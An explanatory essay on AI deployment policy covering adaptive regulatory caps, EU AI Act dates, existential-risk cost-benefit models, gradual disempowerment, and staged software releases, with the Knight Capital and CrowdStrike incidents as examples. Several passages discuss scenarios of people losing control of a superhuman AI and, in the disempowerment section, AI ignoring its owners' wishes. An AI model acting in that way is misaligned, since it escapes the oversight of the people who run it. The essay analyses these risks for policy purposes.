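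Their first theorem concerns a regulator who doesn't know what the firm has learned or exactly how its interests differ from society's. No other combination of taxes, subsidies and limits gives society a better worst case than the cap. In the example, that worst case is 5.3, which society gets if the firm knows no more than the regulator and goes straight to the cap. If the firm's private tests had revealed whether the technology was harmful, the firm would stay out in the harmful case to avoid its own losses, and society's average gain would be 10.7.

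This works because the firm is more willing to take the risk than society is, because it gets a larger share of the gains or suffers a smaller share of the harm. If the firm still holds back, society has at least as much reason to want it to.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator would later want to change the policy. For instance, a regulator might promise a subsidy that grows as the firm expands, then prefer to cancel the rest of it halfway through. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive cap is the only one of the policies with the best guarantee to avoid this problem. At every stage, no replacement is at least as good for society in every case and better in some, so the regulator needs no binding promise to stick to the cap.

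Both theorems assume that the technology is either in a good state, where society always gains from more of it, or in a bad state, where society always loses. A claims system that handles travel claims well but wrongly refuses disabled people fits neither state, and would need at least a separate cap for each kind of claim.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that nobody can lower the technology's level. An insurer with a good fallback can lower it, so a cap designed for irreversible use could restrict that insurer too much. The firm must also lose something when the technology is harmful. An insurer that saves money on every claim it wrongly refuses may lose nothing unless claimants sue or customers leave.

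The hardest practical requirement is a regulator that can measure the level of use and enforce the cap. For the insurer, the regulator could measure the share of claims the system decides without a person. For a general AI model, it could measure the number of users, the range of tasks or the computing power used in training, but a firm could stay within a limit on one of these while expanding the others. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor and enforce them.

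The model can also include time to make the technology safer. A slower start becomes more valuable if safety research can make a dangerous technology safe, and does so more easily while the technology's scale is small. The adaptive cap remains the best policy in this version.

### Option value as a reason to delay laws or prepare for them

People also use option value to argue about when governments should legislate. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), a post from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, uses it to defend restraint. Regulators can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know which problems are real. Rinehart argues that a new rule must be worth the flexibility they lose by adopting it, and that they already have many tools. American agencies can rely on consumer protection and product recalls, and he counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards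 and other documents relevant to AI.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock accept that early rules may be badly designed, but argue that a government can't respond well later unless it starts building the capacity now. They recommend reporting requirements for AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, staff who can test models before release, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly, all of which take years to set up.

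Because a competent regulator takes time to build, starting before a harm appears can be worthwhile even when the harm is unlikely. Suppose building the regulator takes three years and $30 million, and a harm with a 30% chance of appearing would cost the public $200 million a year until the regulator is ready. A government that starts only when the harm appears expects to lose 0.3 × (30 + 3 × 200) = $189 million. Starting now costs $30 million, which is worthwhile if the chance of the harm is above about 5%. This assumes that the regulator can stop the harm once it is ready, which a team with the wrong expertise might not be able to do.

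Rinehart's argument is strongest against detailed rules that would soon be out of date and that lawmakers would struggle to repeal. It is weaker when deployment is hard to reverse. Lawmakers who wait can still act later, but by then firms may have closed training programmes or built other services around the new system, leaving society unable to go back. An agency's existing powers are also of little use if nobody there can tell whether a model is dangerous.

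Winter and Bullock say their measures would place only negligible burdens on AI companies. That seems plausible for whistleblower protection but less so for mandatory testing before release, which would delay a product if the tests took months. They also suggest that almost anything that slightly improves the outcome would be worth its cost, given the stakes. That standard doesn't help a government with a limited budget choose between more inspectors and better computer security.

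### What the EU AI Act allows in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act sorts many systems by use, somewhat like Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox, but its main duties for high-risk uses haven't started. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit assessment, education, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An independent online guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, puts the delays at 16 and 12 months respectively.

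Lawmakers postponed the duties because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up their authorities. They chose fixed dates, which help firms plan but, unlike an adaptive cap, don't change when regulators learn that a system is safer or more dangerous than they thought.

The transition rule also gives firms a reason to hurry. A high-risk system on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the Act's high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches a recruitment system in November 2027 can avoid duties that would apply if it launched the same system a month later. It also has a reason to put off major design improvements, because they would bring the system under the rules.

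Other parts of the Act already apply. Its first bans took effect in February 2025 and cover practices such as social scoring and, with some exceptions, emotion recognition at work. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, including documentation and a copyright policy, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) describes two further bans, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. The grace period for providers of older generative systems to add machine-readable marks to their output ended on the same date.

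According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that is already available, where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider, which could settle the problem sooner or add to the delay.

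The European Commission's *Article 83* page describes what national authorities can do about formal breaches involving high-risk systems, such as a missing declaration of conformity or a failure to register. The authority first gives the provider time to correct the problem. If the breach continues, the authority must restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw the system. This power will probably have little effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply.

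The insurer's system for paying car and travel claims may fall outside the high-risk category, since the only insurance uses Legal 500 lists are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. A tool that helped the insurer choose which adjusters to dismiss would be more likely to qualify as high-risk. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) lists systems that support dismissal decisions as typical examples and warns that a human signature on the final decision won't necessarily exempt them. Other laws may restrict the insurer, but the AI Act's high-risk duties wouldn't stop it from moving every car and travel claim to the new system within one quarter.

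## Weighing a small chance of catastrophe against the cost of delay

An adjuster can reopen a claim that the insurer's system wrongly refused, and a country that adopts a harmful technology too early can usually still change course. But an existential catastrophe kills people or permanently deprives them of the means to recover. Because this harm can't be reversed, ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails in two ways.

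Cost-benefit analysis lets gains in one place make up for losses in another. That works for an insurer that loses $150 million on one project and earns it back on the next. But suppose a society keeps discovering technologies that each have a 95% chance of making it 50% richer and a 5% chance of destroying it. Each one raises its expected wealth, the average across possible outcomes, by 42.5%, so a planner who considers only that average accepts them all. After 20 of them, expected wealth is nearly 1,200 times what it was at the start, but the chance that the society has survived is only 36%.

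People usually correct their estimates of risk by trial and error. Engineers made airliners safer by studying crashes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that nobody can study an existential catastrophe afterwards. A long record without one is only weak evidence of safety, because any society that can check its record must have survived so far. People can learn from near misses and laboratory tests, but only if an automated system behaves the same way once it can do far more harm.

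### What a one-year delay has to achieve

Suppose AI would add half a year's worth of welfare to each year of everyone's life. People have 40 years left on average, so their remaining lives are worth 40 without AI and 60 with it. Delaying AI by a year costs each person 0.5. If the delay also lowers the chance of extinction by x, each person gains 60 × x on average, so the delay is worthwhile for people alive now when

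x > 0.5/60 = 0.83%

That is about 0.8 percentage points, such as a fall from 5% to 4.2%.

Now suppose that 100 more generations of the same size would follow, each with lives worth 120 per person. Extinction would destroy those lives too, but a year's delay now costs later generations nothing, because AI will be there before they are born. The delay is then worthwhile when

x > 0.5/(60 + 100 × 120) = 0.004%

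Counting people who don't exist yet makes the reduction in risk required to justify a delay about 200 times smaller. Two people who agree about everything AI will do can therefore still disagree about the delay if only one of them counts future people.

Discounting removes much of this difference. At a 2% discount rate, welfare of 1.5 a year is worth 1.5/0.02 = 75 today, even if it continues forever.

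| Yearly discount rate | Reduction needed, counting people alive now | Reduction needed, counting later generations too |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 points | 0.004 points |
| 0.5% | 0.92 points | 0.17 points |
| 2% | 1.2 points | 0.67 points |

The 2% discount rate is hard to defend here. Most of it adjusts for money being worth less to richer people, which a measure of welfare already does. Only the 0.5% that Freeman and Groom add for impatience could apply, and many philosophers reject even that when future generations would bear the loss.

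The example also leaves out deaths that earlier AI would prevent. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. Each year, this amounts to about 0.76% of the world's population. If AI could immediately prevent half of these deaths and give each person saved another 20 years, valued as 30, a year's delay would lose the equivalent of an extra 0.11 years per person on average. The required reduction in risk for people alive now would rise from 0.8 percentage points to about 1.

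The example also leaves out dangers other than AI, such as a pandemic that AI could have helped to stop. It assumes that the delay makes AI safer, but that depends on what people do with the year.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In the break-even example, AI's benefit is fixed. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, lets it grow. AI raises consumption by g each year but carries a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, shows that society should keep using it as long as

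δ × v ≤ g

Here v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and that v, the value of life relative to consumption, is 6. The risk is then equivalent to losing 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should use the AI. As people get richer, v rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is 12% from the beginning, and they should never start. Jones calls both risk rates "completely made up", yet switching from one to the other reverses the decision about whether to use the AI.

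When the risk is 1%, the stopping point depends on the *curvature* of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones measures curvature with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so welfare can grow without limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so welfare can't rise above a fixed limit, however much consumption grows.

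| Curvature (γ) | Years of using the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Curvature also means that poorer people would accept more risk than richer people. With γ at 2, Jones's formula implies that a person who consumes half the American average would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept at most 0.8%.

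In a second model, society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts the AI. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking, including cases where AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
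| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk of catastrophe, but longer lives justify a lot. Extra consumption loses value as people get richer, whereas preventing deaths from cancer directly offsets the danger of dying in a catastrophe. A laboratory defending a risky release on these grounds therefore needs evidence that its system will reduce deaths, not just forecasts of growth.

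With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI also halves the death rate. One reason for the difference is that Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler case, he fixes the number of births each year, so doubling lifespans doubles the population. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction for that doubling. Anyone who doubts that a larger population can make up for such a risk can reject that conclusion without rejecting the rest of the model.

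Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. The planner also cannot wait while researchers make the AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added that option, and some pauses proved worthwhile after the code was corrected in 2025.

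In a 2025 paper, "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?", Jones compared AI with Covid-19. He estimated that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If Americans value a life at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, which is more than a year's GDP per person. They could therefore justify an expensive delay even if they gave no weight to future generations, provided the delay removed that much risk.

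### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Jones's planner can be perfectly safe by refusing the AI. But in *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that stagnation isn't safe if a dangerous technology already exists. For example, countries would still have nuclear weapons if technological progress stopped tomorrow.

They distinguish two kinds of danger, which Goff (2025) defines. A *state risk* lasts as long as society stays at a given level of technology. A *transition risk* comes from inventing something new and disappears once the technology is established. The yearly chance of nuclear war is a state risk. The chance that people lose control of the first AI far more capable than they are is a transition risk if they can safely manage every later one.

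Suppose a society has to pass through two dangerous stages before it becomes safe. It spends 40 years in the first, with a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe, and 40 in the second, with a 0.5% annual risk. Its total chance of catastrophe is 21%. If it develops twice as fast, it spends only 20 years in each stage and its total risk falls to 11%. But it reaches the second stage sooner, so its risk over the first 40 years rises from 4% to 11%. Somebody who looked only at those 40 years would wrongly conclude that speed had made the society less safe. If the society stopped for good in the second stage, it would face a 39% chance of catastrophe in the next century and almost certain catastrophe in the end.

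Moving faster doesn't reduce a transition risk, because society has to go through the transition once at any speed. It may increase the risk by leaving less time to prepare. Suppose the same society also faces one transition, with a 5% chance of catastrophe at the slower speed. Its total risk is then 25%. Doubling the speed lowers the total only if the transition risk stays below about 16%.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) applies this trade-off to the launch of advanced AI. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional gain from another year of safety work has fallen to the level of the background risk. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a 90% chance of surviving a launch, another year is worthwhile if it would raise that chance above about 90.1%. Binder calls any estimate of the best level of risk very speculative.

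Faster growth can also make people more willing to pay for safety. As they get richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose by dying. Risk may therefore rise at first and then fall, as some kinds of pollution do when countries get richer. Faster growth would then bring the safer period sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that total risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate, which may easily be high.

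This argument is strong against stopping all technological progress, but much weaker for releasing a particular AI model sooner. In their 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe an acceleration that is neutral between sectors. Acceleration isn't neutral if a laboratory doubles the pace of its capability research while its safety research continues as before. They also acknowledge that acceleration can raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough or if the acceleration itself adds danger.

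Carl Shulman, an existential risk researcher, doubted the part about wealth when he read a 2019 draft. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, he argued that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear defeat, however rich they are. Many countries with nuclear weapons are rich, and they have kept those weapons.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Trammell, Aschenbrenner and Jones assume that a planner can put a finite value on the loss. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, questioned this in a 2009 article about climate change. His *dismal theorem* gives conditions under which society should pay an unlimited amount today for a little more consumption in the future.

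Suppose γ is 2, so an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of what it was. Suppose also that each further tenfold fall is ten times less likely than the last.

| Consumption falls to | Chance | Value of an extra dollar | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

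The last column keeps growing, so the total is infinite and depends almost entirely on the worst and least likely outcomes. A distribution has a *fat tail* when the chance of extreme outcomes falls this slowly. If each step were a thousand times less likely than the one before, the last column would read 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the total would be only about 1.1. Weitzman argued that there is too little data on extreme climate change to rule out a fat tail.

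William Nordhaus, an economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would give up nearly everything they own to avoid a tiny chance of losing it all, which they plainly don't do. Nordhaus also tested extreme cases in his own climate model and found that catastrophe occurred only when the climate was very sensitive, damages were very steep, and governments failed to respond.

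His last point is less reassuring for AI than for the climate. Warming takes decades, so governments can tighten their policies as evidence arrives. If people lost control of an AI system within days, they might have no time to respond.

The infinite loss matters less for extinction than it might seem, because it comes from scenarios in which people survive in ever deeper poverty. Jones gives death a value of zero, so extinction is a very large but finite loss. Weitzman also suggested limiting the loss based on what people pay to avoid dying, but the result then depends heavily on where the planner sets that limit. A cost-benefit study of catastrophe should therefore state how it treats the worst outcomes and show how the result changes under other assumptions.

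### Bostrom for future people and for living ones

Bostrom first became known for arguing that preventing existential catastrophe should come before almost everything else. In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", he estimated that, from a utilitarian point of view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than 10 million years. The universe will remain habitable for billions of years, so even that delay would take away only a small part of what people could achieve.

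Nick Bostrom developed the argument in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). If Earth could support 10^16 future lives, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives on average. He recommended that people who care about humanity as a whole maximise the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe.

His 2026 working paper leads to much shorter delays because he leaves future generations out. He considers *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people, and assumes that it would keep everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average instead of 40. If p is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

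(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, so p < 97%

This figure compares an immediate launch with never launching. The same calculation for the break-even example, where AI raises the value of people's remaining lives from 40 to 60, gives a cut-off of 33%. But a risk worth taking eventually can still be worth reducing first. In that example, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by just 0.8 percentage points.

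Bostrom therefore also considers when to launch. Suppose the risk of disaster starts at 20%, and safety work cuts the remaining risk by a fifth each year. Under his simplest assumptions about timing, the best choice is to wait about three years and launch when the risk is about 10%. But they include a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times the actual rate of 0.76%. With the actual rate, the delay would be about eight years and the risk at launch about 3%. His approach still gives delays of years rather than centuries, but he exaggerates the harm from the first few years of delay.

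In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety work goes fastest just after developers have built the system, because researchers can then study it directly. This favours moving quickly to that point, then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The assumed burst of safety progress is plausible, but he has no data for it. He also shows that launching when tests go well and waiting when they don't is better than fixing a date in advance, provided that the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

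Bostrom also warns that a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it matters. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance explosively afterwards. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, so they are problems to consider when designing a pause rather than evidence that pauses fail.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Bostrom's paper mostly favours rushing ahead, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic said the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the viewpoint of existing people as the whole truth, but thinks it could be part of a better view.

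### The claims of people alive now

People who are dying today have a serious claim against delay. A woman with a fatal illness may lose her only chance of a cure if society waits three years to protect people who won't be born for centuries. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore choose a somewhat shorter delay.

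But living people also have a claim not to be put at risk without their consent. A healthy 20-year-old might well refuse a gamble that her grandfather would accept, and an early launch would force her to take it. Higher average life expectancy doesn't settle their disagreement. Bostrom himself observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once.

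A government might reduce the conflict by speeding up medical AI that it can test in ordinary clinical trials while holding back the most dangerous general systems. The break-even example can't represent this choice because it treats AI as a single thing that arrives all at once.

### Tiny probabilities and invented estimates

If the future is large enough, the argument for future generations can justify almost any sacrifice. Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with "Pascal's mugging", in which an unarmed mugger promises his victim a huge reward in exchange for the victim's wallet. However much the victim doubts the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the exchange look worthwhile on average. Some philosophers conclude that people should ignore chances below a certain size, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and ignoring many tiny risks one by one can add up to ignoring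 a large one.

A tiny threshold doesn't automatically favour delay, either. With 100 later generations, a delay that cuts the risk by 0.004 percentage points is worthwhile, but one that raises it slightly is a terrible mistake. Nobody can measure a change as small as one in 24,000. The argument therefore depends on whether a particular delay reduces the risk at all, and assuming a larger future population doesn't help answer that.

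The chance of an AI catastrophe may not be tiny. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, found a median estimate of 5% for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction.

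These figures lead to different decisions in the break-even example. On the example's assumptions, if the superforecasters are right, the whole risk is smaller than the 0.8-point reduction needed to justify a year's delay for people alive now. If the risk is 5% and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it, the reduction is 0.5 points. That is still too little for people alive now, but more than 100 times the reduction needed if later generations are counted.

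Estimates of the chance of catastrophe record what people believe, and nobody can check them against a history of similar events. But a firm that launches without an estimate still acts as though the risk were acceptable. Decision-makers can instead work out how much a delay would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile, then ask safety researchers whether any planned work could plausibly achieve that. A claim that six months of testing would find a specific kind of failure is easier to examine than a claim that the risk of extinction is 5%.

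### Gradual Disempowerment

The models so far treat catastrophe as a single event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could permanently lose control without a sudden takeover. Firms and governments would replace people with AI because AI was cheaper or better, and each replacement might look sensible.

People now influence large institutions partly because those institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, those institutions can neglect people's interests with less harm to themselves. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss of human influence over the economy, culture or government would spread to the other two. For example, a company that earns more from AI can spend more on lobbying, and a government that depends on AI for revenue has less reason to restrain the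 company.

The insurer can return to human adjusters only if there are still people it could hire. If every insurer has automated, a law could force them all to retrain people, but officials may also be using AI to assess the economy, draft the law and enforce it. Voters may object but be unable to tell whether the advice their government gets serves them. Each organisation could have had a working fallback when it automated, but those fallbacks might have depended on one another.

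The Commonwealth Bank staff who kept their jobs had more power than these voters, because their union could challenge the figures before a tribunal and the bank still needed people to answer customers' calls. If the voice bot had handled every call well, the union would have had less bargaining power, even with the same legal rights.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and permanently lose any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI is not enough by itself. People could depend on AI to run the electricity grid and still have real power over it if they could replace the system or its operators.

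*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* challenges the economic part of the argument. Even if people no longer earn wages, some will own the companies and machines, and governments can tax any income AI systems receive. The essay therefore predicts that power will concentrate in a few people's hands rather than pass from everyone to AI. It finds no good reason why the leaders of a few countries and companies would let themselves lose control, unless the AI is pursuing the wrong goals.

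This is a good objection to the claim that all human beings would lose power, but the dismissed adjuster, who owns no AI company, could still lose it. For most people, a small group with permanent control could be nearly as hard to remove as an AI system. The solutions may differ, though. Broader ownership of capital and stronger limits on governments would help against a small group, but would help less if the AI itself ignored its owners' wishes.

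The same author argues that a gradual danger gives people time to respond, with AI's help. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, notes that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, adds that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the danger but neglect feedback that would slow it, such as organised opposition. Past technologies have provoked strikes, regulation and political movements, so it would be odd if AI provoked none.

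Jedlička's criticism gives reason to think a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but opposition succeeds only if people still have something to bargain with. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* raises a related difficulty with giving everyone a loyal AI assistant. It argues that such assistants would help somewhat but wouldn't solve the problem, because individuals compete for influence with states and corporations that have their own goals.

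People may also lose influence while they still appear to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win business with work that reflects human values less well, important work could move away from what people want even though a person still signs it.

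A regulator can look for early signs of this before anyone settles the larger argument. The regulator could ask every large insurer to name the people who would process claims if its system failed, and count how many insurers name the same contractors. It could also check whether a union, a court or a public vote has recently changed how any organisation uses AI, and whether the officials who review these systems can do that work without using them.

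## Releasing in stages, with limits and a way to stop

A pilot is worth paying for only if the insurer can still stop afterwards. Software companies face the same problem with every product update, and many handle it with a staged release. Engineers call the first small deployment a *canary*, after the birds miners carried because gas affected them sooner than people. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a handbook chapter for engineers who keep online services running, describes the method for websites, and most of it also works for insurance claims.

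### The procedure, step by step

The insurer starts by writing down how much harm it will accept, before anyone sees results. Suppose its adjusters wrongly refuse 2% of claims. It might decide to stop the release if the system wrongly refuses 4%, or if any emergency payment takes more than three days. Google suggests ranking possible measures by how well they reveal problems users would notice, then keeping at most about a dozen. With too many measures, or limits that are too tight, false alarms become so common that staff ignore the checks or turn them off.

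Next, the insurer sends a small, random share of claims to the system. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives. If it receives 5% of all requests, only 1% of the total fail. The low overall failure rate also makes the fault easy to miss, so engineers have to count failures separately for each version.

The insurer then compares these claims with a control group of claims that adjusters decide during the same weeks. Comparing this month with last month is risky, because a hailstorm could make a good system look slow. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to a widely used release tool, recommends a control group of the same size, started at the same time and given the same kind of work. But a fault can still harm both groups. If the system's mistakes overload the payments office, the adjusters' claims will be late too, and the comparison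 will show no difference. The insurer therefore also needs some fixed limits.

How long to wait before expanding the release depends on the fault the insurer wants to detect. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in wrong refusals from 2% to 4%, with a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm if there is no rise, the insurer needs about 1,140 claims in each group. At 1,000 claims a day, a 5% release would collect enough in 23 working days, but a 1% release would take 114. Somebody also has to recheck the decisions, and if customers have 60 days to appeal, a count of appeals after two weeks would be incomplete.

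If the results stay within the limits, the insurer widens the release. It could use a plan like this one:

| Share of claims | Claims a day | Minimum time | Faults it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 2 weeks | Crashes, lost files, payments to the wrong account |
| 5% | 50 | 3 months | Wrong refusals, successful appeals |
| 25% | 250 | 3 months | Backlogs, mistakes on less common claims |
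| 100% | 1,000 | No end date | Rare faults, changes in how customers write claims |

When a measure crosses its limit or the measurements stop arriving, software should send new claims back to the adjusters without waiting for a meeting. The insurer can afford strict limits in the early stages because false alarms cost little then. The full system saves $2 million a month, or about $95,000 a working day, so stopping a 5% release for a day by mistake costs less than $5,000.

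Stopping the system should be easier than restarting it. At the insurer, the engineer on duty or any senior adjuster could stop it without asking permission. To restart it, the head of claims and a risk officer whose bonus doesn't depend on the savings would both have to sign an explanation of what went wrong and what has changed. If a manager with a savings target could restart it alone, they might do so within hours.

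### Google's error budget

Google also limits how much a service can fail before its developers must stop releasing new features. A service with a 99.9% target may fail 0.1% of the time, which gives it an *error budget* of 43.2 minutes over thirty days. A team can count failed requests instead. In *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them.

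Under that policy, a team that has exceeded its budget for the past four weeks halts all changes except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent faults. Releases resume when the service is back within its target. If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it and commit to fixing the cause. The chief technology officer settles disputes over the budget calculation or the policy's requirements.

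The policy stops releases because changes cause roughly 70% of the outages. It doesn't aim for perfect reliability, which would be expensive and delay improvements. Google's *Embracing Risk* points out that users rarely notice the difference between high and extreme reliability, since their phone network fails more often than the service does.

Staging makes the error budget last longer. A version that fails 20% of requests uses up the 43.2-minute budget in 3.6 hours if it receives all traffic, but takes 72 hours if it receives only 5%. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* recommends phased rollouts because the budget they save lets a team launch more often.

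A freeze has risks too. If developers keep writing features during it, the unreleased changes pile up, and Google Cloud (2018) warns that a series of broken releases almost inevitably follows. The team should spend the freeze on repairs and then release any backlog in small pieces.

An error budget works well for small, frequent failures because the team sees them every month and can adjust its pace. Rare disasters don't give the team that feedback. Suppose one service fails for 43.2 minutes every month, while another has a one in 1,000 chance each month of failing for the whole month. Both average 99.9% availability. But the second service will run for about 83 years, on average, before its first failure, and until then its error budget will be unused and won't limit what the team releases.

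The budget also counts a failed request the same whether it delays a game by a second or leaves a widow without her money. A freeze can't undo a leak of every customer's medical records. For harms like these, the insurer needs separate limits and evidence of safety before release, because it can't accept even one such leak a year.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a faulty software deployment cost Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of American share trading, more than $460 million. The account in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) comes from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

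The New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for small investors' orders that day. Knight had written new code for its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

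From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Although the release was staged, Knight learned nothing from each stage before moving to the next, because the exchange's programme hadn't started and the early servers had no live orders from it to process.

Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and no one acted on them. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders for shares Knight had already traded. Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't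 own.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute that the router kept trading. One account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop trading. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within about a second. Even a $200 million limit would have stopped the router in about 80 seconds, and Knight would have lost about $14 million if losses grew in proportion to the positions.

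Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise an alarm. Knight also had no procedure for such an emergency. Its engineers tried to fix the problem while the router was still trading. They made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, because those servers then began running Power Peg too.

Rollback was the wrong response because the old version contained the fault. Knight needed to disconnect the router before looking for the cause, but the SEC found that its technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013), which is less than 3% of what it lost in those 45 minutes.

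### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike, a cyber security company, released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and reverted it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the update had reached about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

Withdrawing the file protected machines that hadn't received it, but didn't restart those that had crashed. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google* reports that the recommended repair was to start each machine in safe mode and delete the file. Staff who couldn't automate this had to do it by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the outage began, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, the programs that protect each machine, were back online.

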